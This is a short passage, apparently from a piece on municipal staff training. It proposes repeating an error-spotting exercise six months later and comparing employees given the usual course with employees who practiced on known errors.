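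Repeating the exercise six months later, with new errors, would show whether the benefit lasts. The city could also give some employees the usual course and have others spend one of its sessions practicing on known errors. Comparing the two groups would help other cities decide how to use the few hours they can usually spare for training.
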